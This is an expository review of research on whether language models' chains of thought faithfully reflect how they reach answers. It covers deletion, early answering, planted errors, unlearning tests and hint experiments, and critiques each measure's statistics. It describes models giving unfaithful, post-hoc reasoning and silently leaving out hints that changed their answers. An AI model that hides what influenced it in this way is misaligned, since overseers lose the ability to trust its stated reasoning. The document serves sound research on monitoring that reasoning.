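Philosophers of causation discuss a well-known example with the same structure. Suzy throws a rock at a bottle and breaks it. Billy would have thrown his own rock if she had not. Suzy's throw caused the break even though the bottle would have broken without it. If both had thrown and their rocks had hit at the same time, each hard enough to break the bottle, the break would have been overdetermined, meaning that it had more than one sufficient cause.

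The chain can be like Suzy's throw, and the model's ability to answer from the question alone like Billy's. The chain then produces the answer, but the model would have given the same answer without it. So if the answer stays the same after the chain is removed, the model could have answered without the chain, but it may still have used it. Step deletion had a similar problem when two steps stated the same total, but a tester could delete both steps. Here the backup is in the model's weights, so no edit to the chain can remove it.

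A low score is weak evidence that a model ignored its chain if the model can answer the question without it. In a hypothetical example, suppose a model uses half of its chains and ignores the other half, and an ignored chain gets a low score 95% of the time. On questions the model can answer without the chain, a chain it used might also get a low score 90% of the time. A low score then raises the probability that the model ignored the chain from 50% to only 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.90) = 51%. On questions it cannot answer without the chain, a chain it used might get a low score only 10% of the time, so a low score raises the probability to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.10) = 90%. This difference is a good reason to measure question-only accuracy first, as Garcia recommends for corruption studies.

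In practice, models seem not to use their ability to answer without the stated reasoning, since the Llama model that Wang and colleagues tested could answer most school science questions without its chain of thought but nearly always followed a replacement chain.

### Model size and reliance on the chain

In 2023, Lanham and colleagues compared assistant models ranging from 810 million to 175 billion parameters. They measured how often a model's answer changed when it wrote a chain of thought first, a comparison equivalent to early answering with no sentences kept. On seven of the eight tasks, the 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer more often than the 175-billion-parameter one. On six of them, it also did so more often than the smaller models, which gained little or no accuracy from reasoning.

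Lanham and colleagues then varied the difficulty of the task by using addition problems with 2, 4, 8 or 16 numbers of two or three digits each. The larger the model and the easier the problem, the more often the answer was the same with and without a chain. They concluded that only models of a certain ability, and no higher, seem to produce faithful chains on a given task. They suggested that people who need faithful explanations might have to choose a less capable model, especially for easy tasks.

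The obvious reply is that the measure tracks ability. If a model gives two different answers to a question with one correct answer, at least one of them is wrong. So the share of changed answers cannot exceed the two error rates added together:

share changed ≤ (1 − accuracy without chain) + (1 − accuracy with chain)

On ARC Easy, where the largest model was right 96% of the time with or without a chain, the share of answers that differ between the two conditions can be at most 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08. On AQuA the sum is 0.72 + 0.57 = 1.29, which sets no limit because it exceeds 1. A better model makes fewer errors, so fewer of its answers can change, even if it relies on its chain as much as a weaker model does. A fairer comparison would match the models on question-only accuracy. People also tend to give better models harder work, so a model that relies less on its chain for a fixed set of questions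 may not rely on it less in everyday use.

Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, repeated the size comparison with three families of open models. They pointed out that weak models can also give the same answer twice for a trivial reason. A model that always picks option A gives the same answer with and without a chain, whatever the chain contains. To correct for this, they asked each question twice without a chain, shuffling the answer options in between, and counted how often the model picked the same letter:

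normalised match rate = (share of answers that are the same with and without a chain) / (share of letters that are the same after shuffling)

In Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, the raw match rate fell with size until 1 billion parameters and then rose. The 2023 study found the same pattern, but with the turn at 13 billion. Normalisation made this pattern much shallower, so letter bias explained most of the small models' high match rates. Larger Llama 2 models relied less on their chains by either measure. On addition problems, the 13-billion-parameter Llama relied on its chain the most for both two-digit and three-digit numbers, so the effect of difficulty did not reappear, although three model sizes are too few to rule it out.

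The raw match rate had almost no linear relation to accuracy (R² = 0.025), but after normalisation R² was 0.74. Bentham and colleagues therefore warn against using the rate of changed answers to measure faithfulness, since this measure would imply that models reason differently from their explanations whenever they solve a task well.

Part of the correlation probably comes from the correction itself, which never lowers a score and raises the scores of accurate models the most. A model that always picks A gives the same answer with and without a chain, and picks the same letter when the options are reordered, so it gets 1/1 = 1. A model that is always right on four-option questions also gives the same answer with and without a chain, but it follows the correct option to its new letter and picks the same letter only a quarter of the time, so it gets 1/0.25 = 4. The limit set by the error rates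 doesn't depend on this correction, and it is the better reason to distrust the size comparison.

Bentham and colleagues also suggest that capable models may store the content of a reasoning chain in their weights and use it without writing it down. They propose editing that knowledge and checking whether the answer changes. The unlearning tests described below do something similar.

### How a model gets the answer back

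A model can arrive at its original answer after an edit in several ways:

| Route | What the model does | What the tester sees |
|---|---|---|
| Single pass | Computes the answer from the question without writing any working | The right answer with no chain |
| Rederivation | Works out the missing content again, in writing or silently | The same answer after a deletion or a cut |
| Correction | Notices that a step is wrong and works from the right value | The same answer after a planted error |

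A model can answer in a single pass without any written reasoning, but to correct an error in the reasoning, it must have read the step that contained it. The tests count both cases as unchanged answers, so a model that checks its reasoning carefully can score lower than one that copies whatever it reads.

### Recovery from unhelpful thoughts

Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, tested whether models return to the right answer when their reasoning starts badly. They put a passage at the beginning of the model's reasoning and let it continue. The passages were of four kinds:

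- rambling with no information about the problem
- reasoning about an unrelated question
- reasoning about a slightly altered version of the question
- reasoning about the right question that ended in a wrong answer

The experiments used versions of DeepSeek-R1 with 7 to 70 billion parameters on mathematics, science and coding questions. Without a planted passage, every model had an average accuracy above 70%. All four kinds of passage lowered accuracy, by as much as 92% of its original value. Yet when asked directly, the models could usually recognise the first three kinds as unhelpful, and the larger models recognised unrelated reasoning almost perfectly.

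These models could have answered correctly by starting again, but they often continued from the planted text. Size also had the opposite effect from what the 2023 comparison would suggest. When Yang and colleagues planted only the first tenth of an unrelated passage, the smallest model's accuracy was 1.3 times that of the largest. Two other families of reasoning models showed a similar pattern. A larger model may therefore be better able to answer without its chain of thought and still be more easily misled by it.

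Yang and colleagues read 30 successful and 30 failed attempts by the 70-billion-parameter model with these short passages. In 16 of the successes, the model identified during its reasoning that it was working on the wrong question. In nine, it never identified the error but reasoned through the right question in its final response. The other five were lucky guesses. In 28 of the failures, the model continued with the unrelated topic.

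Adding "But wait, let me think again" after the passage raised accuracy by 0.15 to 0.34 for wrong solutions and full-length altered questions, but accuracy was still about half its normal level or less. The reasoning models that von Recum and colleagues tested recovered much more often, probably because most of the edits in that study were short and left the models' own earlier reasoning in place. The passages here replaced the start of the reasoning, and many ended with a complete answer.

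### Recovery from a planted sum

Results differ for smaller errors. Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, had GPT-5 write the opening of a solution, ending in one wrong calculation. The tested model then continued the reasoning and wrote a final answer. In one problem, a woman has 16 eggs a day, eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest for $2 each. The planted opening gave 3 + 4 as 6. The model used this wrong sum in its reasoning and calculated that the woman earned $20, but its final answer was the correct $18.

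On GSM8K problems with such errors, three versions of DeepSeek-R1 reached a wrong conclusion in their reasoning but still gave the right final answer in 55% to 77% of cases. They explicitly corrected the error in their reasoning in fewer than 6% of cases. Qwen3-4B explicitly corrected it in 42.7% of cases and recovered only in the final answer in 20.1%. Memorised answers cannot explain the result, because it persisted when Phan and colleagues changed the names, numbers and settings of the problems.

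They considered the possibility that the models ignored the faulty reasoning and solved the problem again from the question. To test it, they hid the question, so that only the faulty reasoning remained when the model wrote its final answer. They also tried ending the reasoning straight after the error, and making the final answer begin with "Based on my thinking above". The table shows how often each model recovered only in its final answer on GSM8K, as a percentage:

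| Model | Standard test | Reasoning ended after the error | Question hidden | Answer refers to the reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 20.1 | 80.5 | 12.1 | 12.2 |
| R1-8B | 55.1 | 67.3 | 41.4 | 31.6 |
| R1-14B | 77.4 | 77.6 | 62.0 | 55.3 |
| R1-32B | 74.0 | 80.1 | 66.8 | 62.6 |

Recovery without the question was somewhat less common, but it remained frequent in the larger models. On MATH500, hiding the question lowered the rate for R1-32B from 53.8% to 46.2%. (For Qwen3-4B, the paper gives two different standard rates on MATH500, 5.8% and 10.8%.)

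Phan and colleagues conclude that the models do not simply ignore the faulty reasoning. The test only partly shows this, because the reasoning repeats most of the question. In the printed example, the faulty chain includes the numbers 3, 4 and 16 and the price of $2, so the model can solve the problem again from those. It used the facts in the chain but didn't use the arithmetic. A stricter test would also remove the facts, although the model might then have nothing to work with.

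The printed final answers also contain a full solution, including the line 3 + 4 = 7, so anyone who reads the whole response can see the recovery. In these examples, the model works out the answer again in writing, rather than in a single pass, without mentioning the contradiction. Yang and colleagues saw the same thing in nine of their 30 successes. A tester who reads only the option letter or the number at the end would count this as a case where the model ignored the reasoning.

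Some evidence suggests that the models detect the error internally. Phan and colleagues compared internal states during final answers that recovered from faulty reasoning with those during final answers that followed correct reasoning, and took the average difference. Adding this difference to Qwen3-4B's states raised its accuracy on GSM8K problems with planted errors from 77% to nearly 90%, and subtracting it lowered accuracy to just over 50%. Adding it also helped models find mistakes in other people's solutions. But the difference could reflect recalculation in the response as well as error detection.

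Models correct their own mistakes far less often than planted ones. On ordinary GSM8K problems, R1-32B's reasoning reached a wrong conclusion 5.5% of the time, and the final answer was right in only about one in eleven of these cases. This is probably because GPT-5 planted errors in sums the model could easily do, while the model's own errors occur where it has difficulty. Tests with planted mistakes can therefore make a model's answers look less dependent on its reasoning than they are when the model wrote all the reasoning itself.

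### When the answer becomes fixed

A model can answer in a single pass only if it can find the answer before it writes anything. In *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026) used controlled multi-step arithmetic problems to study when the model's internal states determine the answer and how strongly the information in the chain affects it. The models computed the intermediate results and the answer while writing the chain, and had not derived the answer when they finished reading the problem.

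Kudo and colleagues conclude that such chains faithfully reflect the model's internal computation. For these problems, at least, the model had no other way to reach the answer, so a low erasure score would have been strong evidence against a chain. Boppana and colleagues' forced answers on MMLU-Redux suggest that this conclusion doesn't extend to questions a model can answer from memory. As models improve, they can also solve more problems without written reasoning. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45% of Greenblatt's competition problems this way.

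### The same questions in eight languages

Easy and hard questions differ in more than how much the model needs its chain of thought. Resck, Sun and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *The Reliance Hypothesis* by giving the same models the same questions in different languages. Models learn less from languages with little online text, so they should be less able to recall facts in those languages. The study tested four open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters on 1,347 multiple-choice questions in English, Spanish, Chinese, Japanese, Arabic, Bengali, Swahili and Yoruba. Four of the eight subjects, such as world religions, mainly required knowledge, and the other four, such as formal logic, mainly required reasoning.

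Resck and colleagues edited each chain by cutting it to its first third, replacing all of it with dots, swapping one word for its opposite, or rewording most of it. They measured how far the log-probability of the original answer fell. On the knowledge questions, every edit except the cut to one third had a significantly larger effect in languages with less text. On the reasoning questions, no edit showed this pattern.

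The difference between languages is clearest with the wrong word. On knowledge questions, it lowered the log-probability of the answer by more than 0.01 in 4% of cases in English and 35% in Yoruba. In those cases, the size of the drop did not differ significantly between languages. So the models relied on their chains for more answers in Yoruba, but no more heavily for each one. This would be expected if recall were a backup that is either available for a given question or not.

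Individual answers show the same pattern. Among knowledge questions with a valid response in both languages, the wrong word changed only the Yoruba answer 80 times and only the English answer 9 times. On reasoning questions, the figures were 73 and 40.

Models relied on the chain much more in languages where they were less confident. On knowledge questions after a wrong word, the correlation between confidence and reliance was −0.97. Within each language, however, the correlation was about zero. If models rely on the chain because they can't answer from the question alone, one might expect them to rely on it more for their less certain answers within each language too. But confidence here is the probability of the answer after the model has written its chain, and its median was 1.00, so it is a poor measure of whether the model could have answered from the question alone. Question-only accuracy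 for each item would be a better test.

The sample is also incomplete, because the models gave valid responses to 97% of the English questions but only 35% of the Yoruba ones. Swahili and Yoruba account for most of the range in the amount of available text. The gap between knowledge and reasoning questions remained under several statistical controls, but it shrank and lost statistical significance when Resck and colleagues kept only clean one-word edits, only groups with at least 30 responses, or only the two models with the most complete data. They also note that reliance is only one part of faithfulness.

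### Removing a step from the model's weights

Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, try to remove the backup as well. Their test, Faithfulness by Unlearning Reasoning steps (FUR), changes the model's weights so that it is less likely to produce the content of a step. It works like this:

1. Ask the model each question with and without a chain, and keep the questions on which the two answers agree.
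2. Split the chain into sentences and choose one.
3. Train the model for five rounds to give that sentence's content words a lower probability. Update only the part of each layer that earlier research had linked to stored facts. To limit other damage, also train the model to keep its predictions unchanged on four sentences from other chains.
4. Ask the altered model the question again, without a chain, and compare its answer with the original one.
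5. Go back to the original model and repeat the procedure with the next sentence.

The chain counts as faithful if the answer changes after any of its steps has been unlearned. There is also a graded score for each step:

step score = p(A | Q, original model) − p(A | Q, model after unlearning the step)

Unlearning a reasoning step works like a comprehensiveness test, except that it changes the model and keeps the text the same. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model gives "eyeglasses" a probability of 0.90 as an object that refracts light. If that probability falls to 0.35 after the model unlearns "Refract means to bend light", the step scores the difference, 0.55.

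Tutek and colleagues tested four models on four sets of multiple-choice questions and compared FUR with a version of the mistake test. The table shows the percentage of questions on which the answer changed, with FUR first and the mistake test second:

| Model | ARC Challenge | OpenBookQA | Sports | StrategyQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 40 / 16 | 44 / 18 | 29 / 30 | 31 / 32 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 64 / 31 | 69 / 46 | 65 / 65 | 71 / 48 |
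| Mistral-7B | 40 / 32 | 60 / 36 | 45 / 37 | 48 / 30 |
| Phi-3-mini | 39 / 28 | 46 / 38 | 54 / 52 | 22 / 50 |

FUR changed more answers in 12 of the 16 comparisons. Tutek and colleagues conclude that tests which edit only the text may underestimate faithfulness. When unlearning changed an answer, the model's new chain also supported a different option in 67% to 94% of cases, depending on the model and dataset. People's ratings of how well a step supported the answer had a correlation of only 0.15 with the step scores, so plausibility is again a poor guide to faithfulness.

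FUR doesn't fully solve the problem of backups. If Suzy and Billy both take their rocks from one pile, removing the pile stops them both. Likewise, unlearning a fact can change the answer even when the model reaches it by a route other than the written chain, if that route uses the same fact. If the route uses different facts, the answer stays the same. Tutek and colleagues therefore list three explanations for an unchanged answer: the unlearning may have failed to remove the fact, the model may have had several valid routes to the answer, or the chain may have been unfaithful.

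The altered model also never sees the chain when it answers. A changed answer suggests that the chain contains knowledge the direct answer depends on, not that the model got that knowledge from the chain. Reasoning written after the answer was settled could pass the test if it described the right facts. Dependence on the same knowledge is a reasonable meaning of faithfulness, but it differs from what the text edits measure.

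### Damage from unlearning

Unlearning can also change an answer by damaging the model in other ways. Tutek and colleagues checked for this and found little damage. After unlearning a step, the models gave the same answers to 94.8% to 99.5% of other questions from the same dataset, and their average MMLU accuracy fell by at most 0.3 points. The answer changed more often when unlearning reduced the step's probability further, with a correlation of 0.935. They take this as a sign that the chains are generally faithful, although stronger unlearning would probably also do more accidental damage.

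Mitsuhashi, Morio and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling the Effects of Unlearning in Measuring Parametric Faithfulness of Chain-of-Thought*, added the missing baseline. They repeated the procedure but had the model unlearn an irrelevant sentence of similar length, or the original step with its words in random order. These are the percentages of questions on which Llama-3-8B's answer changed:

| Dataset | Original step | Irrelevant sentence | Shuffled words |
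|---|---|---|---|
| ARC Challenge | 40.6 | 22.3 | 27.4 |
| OpenBookQA | 43.1 | 23.9 | 28.9 |
| Sports | 26.9 | 17.0 | 19.3 |
| StrategyQA | 34.4 | 25.3 | 23.1 |
| Average | 36.3 | 22.1 | 24.7 |

In one case, unlearning a sentence about how long objects take to decompose changed the answer to a question about refracting light. On average, unlearning the original step changed the answer only 14.2 percentage points more often than unlearning an irrelevant sentence did. Tutek and colleagues described their figures as a lower bound on faithfulness, but the figures are a lower bound only if every changed answer is due to the content of the unlearned step.

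The damage can look so small in one check and so large in the other partly because a change from any single step is enough to count. Suppose unlearning a sentence has a 2% chance of changing the answer to an unrelated question. For a chain with seven steps, the probability of at least one change is 1 − 0.98⁷, or about 13%. Mitsuhashi and colleagues found that scores rose with the number of steps for irrelevant sentences as well as for real ones. Like the old erasure scores, these results mean little without a random baseline.

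Subtracting the baseline may not exactly isolate the step's effect. A model can partly reconstruct a sentence from its shuffled words, and some irrelevant sentences may do more damage than others. The gap between real steps and the baselines was much smaller in the 70-billion-parameter Llama than in the 8-billion-parameter one. Mitsuhashi and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways to reach an answer, which would make overdetermination worse with size. But they used the smaller model's training settings for the larger one, so weaker unlearning could explain part of the difference.

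FUR also works best on facts. Tutek and colleagues chose questions in ordinary language partly because facts are easier to unlearn than arithmetic. The meaning of "refract" is a plausible target for unlearning, but a model that unlearned how to subtract 9 from 24 might lose much more than one step of its reasoning about Maya's pens.

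## Checking the scores against chains of known faithfulness

The tests described so far can give opposite verdicts on the same chain, so researchers have begun to test the tests. Ideally they would use chains already known to be faithful or unfaithful, but nobody can watch a model reason and label its chains accordingly. They have relied on three substitutes:

| Standard | How it works | Main weakness |
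|---|---|---|
| Human labels | People read chains and mark each one faithful or unfaithful | People see only the text, so the labels may record plausibility |
| Edited models | Researchers change a fact in a model, so that they know which explanation fits it | The edit may not work, and the results may hold only for the constructed task |
| Other scores | Researchers check whether several scores agree or improve together | Scores may share a fault, or disagree because they measure different things |

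### What the human labels record

FaithCoT-Bench, the labelled collection by Shen and colleagues, contains chains from Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Its 378 questions cover logic, algebra, common misconceptions and advanced biology. Two annotators labelled the chains independently, discussed the cases they disagreed on or felt unsure about, and dropped those they could not resolve. Their final agreement, corrected for chance, was between 81 and 97, where 100 is perfect. This figure was calculated after the discussions, so it doesn't show how often two people would agree without them.

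Shen and colleagues acknowledge that a model's internal reasoning can't be observed, so their annotators looked for eight signs in the text, such as skipped steps, unexplained reversals and one-sided arguments for the chosen option. Skipped steps were the most common sign, at 24%. But a model may skip a step in its account and still describe the rest of its process accurately.

Faithfulness labels can be uncertain. In one example, a model was asked what "coma" originally stood for. It wrote that the word comes from Greek and concluded, correctly, that it did not stand for anything. The annotators marked the chain as unfaithful because they judged that the conclusion overturned the earlier reasoning without explanation. But a word borrowed from Greek is not an abbreviation, so the conclusion follows reasonably well from the earlier steps.

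Shen and colleagues used the labels to compare eleven ways of detecting unfaithful chains. Averaged over the 16 combinations of model and dataset, the F1 score was 32 for random guessing, 36 for step removal, 40 for paraphrasing, 41 for early answering and 45 for inserted mistakes. A language model that read and judged the whole chain scored 62. Beating random guessing on F1 means little, because a detector can do it without distinguishing unfaithful chains from faithful ones. If 30% of chains are unfaithful, flipping a coin for each chain scores about 38, while flagging every chain scores 46.

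### A score that ranks chains the wrong way round

Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi avoid this problem in *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* by using AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Here, AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen faithful chain gets a higher faithfulness score than a randomly chosen unfaithful one, counting ties as half. It is 1 if every faithful chain scores higher than every unfaithful one, and 0.5 if the scores are random.

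FaithCoT-Bench was released with leave-one-out scores for step deletion, in which a higher score is meant to indicate a more faithful chain. Against the annotators' labels, these scores had an AUROC of 0.349 (95% interval 0.305 to 0.389). This means that in about 65 of 100 random pairs of one faithful and one unfaithful chain, the unfaithful chain scored higher.

The averages show which chains cause the reversal:

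| Chain | Average leave-one-out score |
|---|---|
| Faithful, correct answer | 0.230 |
| Faithful, wrong answer | 0.371 |
| Unfaithful, wrong answer | 0.397 |
| Unfaithful (post-hoc), correct answer | 0.405 |

Angdembay and colleagues suggest that the score measures how much the answer depends on the text. A model that really solved the problem can work out the answer again when a step is missing, so its chain gets a low score. They argue that a model that wrote its chain to justify an answer it had already chosen cannot make up for the missing step.

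The first half of this explanation fits the evidence on recomputed answers. The second half is less convincing, because a model that settled on its answer before writing should be able to repeat it without the chain. The difficulty of the questions might explain the pattern better. On an easy question, a model writes a clean chain that it doesn't need, while on a hard one it may skip steps and depend on what it has written. Annotators would then call the easy chain faithful and the hard one unfaithful, and the leave-one-out score would rank them the other way round. In that case, the disagreement would be due at least partly to the labels.

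The reversal was strongest among correct answers, where AUROC was 0.333. Among wrong answers it was 0.470, too close to 0.5 to distinguish from chance. A related measure was also reversed, with an AUROC of 0.374 over all chains. This measure is the average change in the answer probabilities as each further step is revealed. It resembles early answering, so the problem is not limited to deletion.

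These results come from 633 chains by Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, the only two models in the benchmark with stored leave-one-out scores. AUROC was 0.43 for one model and 0.29 for the other. Larger models can answer more questions without their chains, which might make the reversal worse, but the study did not test this.

Angdembay and colleagues also found that the benchmark's documentation had swapped the codes for correct and wrong answers. They used the stored answers to confirm the correct coding, and the maintainers corrected the documentation in July 2026. The mistake did not affect the labels.

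### Comparison with a judge and with the correct answers

Labeling every chain with a wrong answer as unfaithful gave an AUROC of 0.696 on the same 633 chains. The leave-one-out score reaches only 0.651, even when reversed. The rule works because 69% of the unfaithful chains in the release had wrong answers. The annotators could probably see whether an answer was right, which may have influenced their labels. The 69% is also specific to that release, since an earlier version of the labels gives about 52%.

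Angdembay and colleagues got better results by prompting GPT-4o-mini to judge the chains. They gave it the question, the options and the chain, but not the correct answer, and asked for an unfaithfulness score from 0 to 100. Over all 1,303 labelled chains, the judge's AUROC was 0.782, compared with 0.703 for predicting unfaithfulness only from whether the answer was wrong. Its AUROC was 0.830 among chains with correct answers and 0.679 among those with wrong ones, so it detected more than whether the answer was correct.

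The comparison favours the judge, though, because it reads the same text as the annotators and has instructions to look for similar signs. A judge that only recognised plausible writing could also do well. The real judge's lead over the leave-one-out score shows that it agrees more with the annotators. That would show it is better at identifying how the model reasoned only if the annotators could identify this themselves.

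To rely less on the annotators, Angdembay and colleagues built a second test using hints. They took questions that a model had answered wrongly and added a hint suggesting the correct answer. They kept the chains that switched to this answer without mentioning the hint, and compared them with chains that reached correct answers without help. On algebra problems, the leave-one-out score again tended to rank the hinted chains as more faithful than the unaided ones, with an AUROC of 0.389 for Llama and 0.251 for Qwen.

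This replication is not fully independent. The unhinted chains come from questions the model could already solve, so deletions should have little effect on them. The hint may also have been unnecessary in many cases, since Llama solved 59% of the supposedly hint-dependent problems on one more try without it. Angdembay and colleagues accept that the test mainly confirms their explanation about coupling.

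### Models edited so that the reason is known

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, use edited models instead of annotators. For a question such as "Is Rihanna a singer?", they edit one copy of a model to hold the false claim that she is a researcher and another copy to hold the false claim that she is a lawyer. Both should answer "no", but for different reasons. An explanation that calls her a researcher is faithful for the first copy and unfaithful for the second.

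They measure a score's diagnosticity, the share of such pairs in which it rates the faithful explanation higher:

diagnosticity = (1/|Z|) × the sum, over all pairs (u, v) in Z, of (1 if F(u) > F(v), otherwise 0)

Z is the set of pairs, u is the faithful explanation, v is the unfaithful one, and F is the score under test. A random score without ties would get about 0.5. Chan and colleagues introduced the measure in 2022 for highlighted input, using random importance numbers as the unfaithful explanations. Random text would not make a sensible chain, so Zaman and Srivastava needed the edits.

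Their other tasks follow the same principle. In the counting task, for example, the model has to say how many of "countertop", "grape" and "kiwifruit" are fruits. An edit that turns the countertop into a fruit and the grape into furniture leaves the answer at two but changes the reason. The other tasks are analogies between cities and countries, and questions that need several facts. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B, followed by Gemma-2-9B:

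| Score | Fact check | Analogy | Counting | Several facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early answering | 0.752 / 0.416 | 0.501 / 0.300 | 0.468 / 0.286 | 0.490 / 0.465 |
| Filler text | 0.824 / 0.280 | 0.554 / 0.551 | 0.432 / 0.266 | 0.515 / 0.470 |
| Inserted mistakes | 0.493 / 0.405 | 0.580 / 0.599 | 0.579 / 0.417 | 0.440 / 0.550 |
| Paraphrase | 0.561 / 0.563 | 0.561 / 0.509 | 0.609 / 0.581 | 0.510 / 0.535 |

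Paraphrasing had the highest average (0.55), followed by inserted mistakes (0.51), filler (0.49) and early answering (0.46). Paraphrasing was significantly better than 0.5 in five of its eight results. No score was significantly better than 0.5 on the questions that need several facts, which are closest to ordinary reasoning. Tests with Qwen models of 7, 32 and 72 billion parameters showed no consistent effect of size.

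Filler has both the best and the worst result in the table, depending on the model and task. Its score is the answer's probability with the explanation minus the answer's probability with the filler. If both explanations in a pair get the same filler, the second term cancels out, and the comparison depends only on which explanation makes the answer more probable. An explanation can make the answer more probable without matching the fact the model was using, and for Gemma on the counting task, the unfaithful explanation would usually have raised the probability more than the faithful one.

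Zaman and Srivastava also report that scores based on probabilities do much better than scores that record only whether the answer changed. For Qwen on the fact-checking task, early answering got 0.752 with probabilities and 0.030 without them. Much of this gap probably comes from the formula, which counts ties as failures. If cutting either explanation leaves the answer unchanged, a yes-or-no score gives both the same value, which is a tie. So 0.030 does not mean that the score ranked the unfaithful explanation higher in 97% of pairs. AUROC, which gives half credit for ties, would be a fairer measure of such scores.

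### Did the edits work?

The method assumes that the model bases its answer on the edited fact. In the main experiments, Zaman and Srivastava put this fact in the prompt without changing the model's weights. As a check, they compared the perplexity of the two explanations, which should be lower for the faithful one. It was lower in nearly all the fact-checking pairs, but in fewer than half of the analogy pairs. The analogy results are therefore hard to interpret, since a false claim about a famous capital may not have influenced the model.

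Editing the weights instead gave lower diagnosticity overall but similar patterns within each task, with correlations between 0.90 and 0.96. The main experiments are also limited because they used explanations written to fit the edits, not ones the tested model had produced. When Qwen wrote its own explanations, it often left out the edited fact in the analogy and counting tasks, so even when the reason for a model's answer is known, its chain may not state it.

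Gur-Arieh, Marasović and Geva (2026) construct a different kind of test in *Faithfulness metrics don't measure faithfulness*. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, the outputs of their tasks show which intermediate computations the model must have done. Angdembay and colleagues report that scores based on perturbing the chain had AUROCs below chance in this test too. This supports Angdembay and colleagues' own finding without relying on annotators, although this kind of known faithfulness may not generalize to other tasks.

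Constructed chains can also differ from the ones researchers want to detect. Angdembay and colleagues gave seven models the correct answers to mathematics problems and asked them to justify those answers. Small classifiers trained on the models' internal states could distinguish these justifications from genuine solutions in all seven models. But in Llama and Qwen, the only two models that could be compared with the human labels, the classifiers did not reliably recognise chains labelled unfaithful. Classifiers trained on Llama's hinted mathematics chains did somewhat better, but only for its wrong answers, and this approach failed for Qwen. A score that detects justifications written on request may therefore miss other kinds of unfaithfulness.

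### Leaving out a hint and depending on the chain

Scores can disagree even when each works as intended. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, study chains that fail the common hint test and apply two other tests to them:

| Test | The chain counts as faithful if | What this measures |
|---|---|---|
| Hint | It acknowledges a hint that changed the answer | Whether the chain reports a known influence |
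| Filler | Replacing it with three dots changes the answer | Whether the answer depends on having the chain |
| Unlearning (FUR) | Unlearning one of its steps changes the answer given without a chain | Whether the answer depends on knowledge in the chain |

They hinted at an answer in three ways: by saying that a Stanford professor favoured it, by giving it in metadata, or by marking it with black squares, as in the worked examples before the question. On ARC-Easy, the professor hint led Gemma-3-4B to switch to the suggested answer on 1,427 of 2,376 questions. A judge found that 1,181 of these chains (83%) did not acknowledge the hint, but 531 of the 1,181 (45%) passed the filler test. The unlearning test could be applied to only 711 of the 1,181, of which 239 (34%) passed.

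These verdicts are compatible. Suppose the question about Maya's pens includes a remark that a professor favours 13. The model writes "She gives away 9 pens and then 2 more, so 24 − 11 = 13" and answers 13, but it answers 15 when dots replace the chain. The chain passes the filler test because the two invented pens changed the answer. It fails the hint test because a reader can't tell why the model invented them. The hint test result matters more to someone checking for hidden influences.

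Zaman and Srivastava describe many omissions as incompleteness, not unfaithfulness, since a short text can't report everything that affects an answer. This is a fair objection to treating the hint test as a complete measure of faithfulness. But omitting the hint still matters, because it is the one factor known to have changed the answer.

The share that passed the filler test also varied widely with the hint. On OpenBookQA, 47 of 65 such chains from Qwen3-32B passed when the hint was black squares, but only one of 471 from Llama-3.3-70B passed when it was metadata. The metadata hint gives the answer outright, so a model can copy it with or without a chain. The unlearning pass rates also lack the irrelevant-sentence baseline that Mitsuhashi and colleagues used.

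### How a silent hint reaches the answer

Zaman and Srivastava also measured how much of the hint's effect passes through the chain. Let Q_h be the question with the hint and C_h the chain written for it, while Q and C are the versions without the hint. For the hinted option H they compute, averaged over questions:

direct effect = p(H | Q_h, C) − p(H | Q, C)

indirect effect = p(H | Q, C_h) − p(H | Q, C)

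Suppose the probability of 13 is 0.02 with the plain question and its own chain, 0.10 when only the remark is added, and 0.70 when only the chain is replaced by the one with the invented pens. The direct effect is 0.08 and the indirect effect is 0.68, so the hint works mainly by changing the chain.

With the professor hint, the indirect effect was clearly above zero for the three smaller models on all three datasets. The direct effect was usually larger for metadata, and the indirect effect was usually larger for black squares. So a chain that omits a hint can still carry the hint's influence, as Macar and colleagues found with transplanted chains. The same objection applies here. Almost any chain that argues for an option would make that option more probable, so the indirect effect is only weak evidence that the text describes how the model first reached its answer.

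Their other argument for incompleteness uses repeated sampling. They generated 128 chains per question and kept the n chains that ended in the hinted answer. If c of these acknowledge the hint, the chance that at least one of k randomly chosen chains does so is

faithful@k = 1 − (number of ways to choose k from n − c) / (number of ways to choose k from n)

With the professor hint, the probability that at least one of k chains mentioned the hint rose to nearly 0.9 for Gemma at k = 16, averaged over datasets. Zaman and Srivastava take this rise as a sign that the chains that don't mention the hint are incomplete. But any behaviour that sometimes occurs is more likely to appear at least once in a larger sample. If each chain independently mentioned the hint 13% of the time, at least one of 16 chains would mention it with probability 1 − 0.87¹⁶ = 0.89. The rise could therefore occur whether the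 model always used the hint in the same way or its occasional mentions reflected a different process.

For the metadata and black-squares hints, faithful@k stayed nearly flat in most of the smaller models. Zaman and Srivastava argue that random variation would have produced similar growth for every hint. But if the models almost never mention those two hints, random variation would produce little growth for them, even with many samples.

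The judge that looked for acknowledgements was also unreliable. It agreed with human annotations in 80% of cases, but only 36% of the acknowledgements it reported were real, and it found only 31% of the real ones. Zaman and Srivastava therefore repeated the filler and unlearning tests on chains that contained no words from the hint, and the results changed little.

### Training on one score and measuring the others

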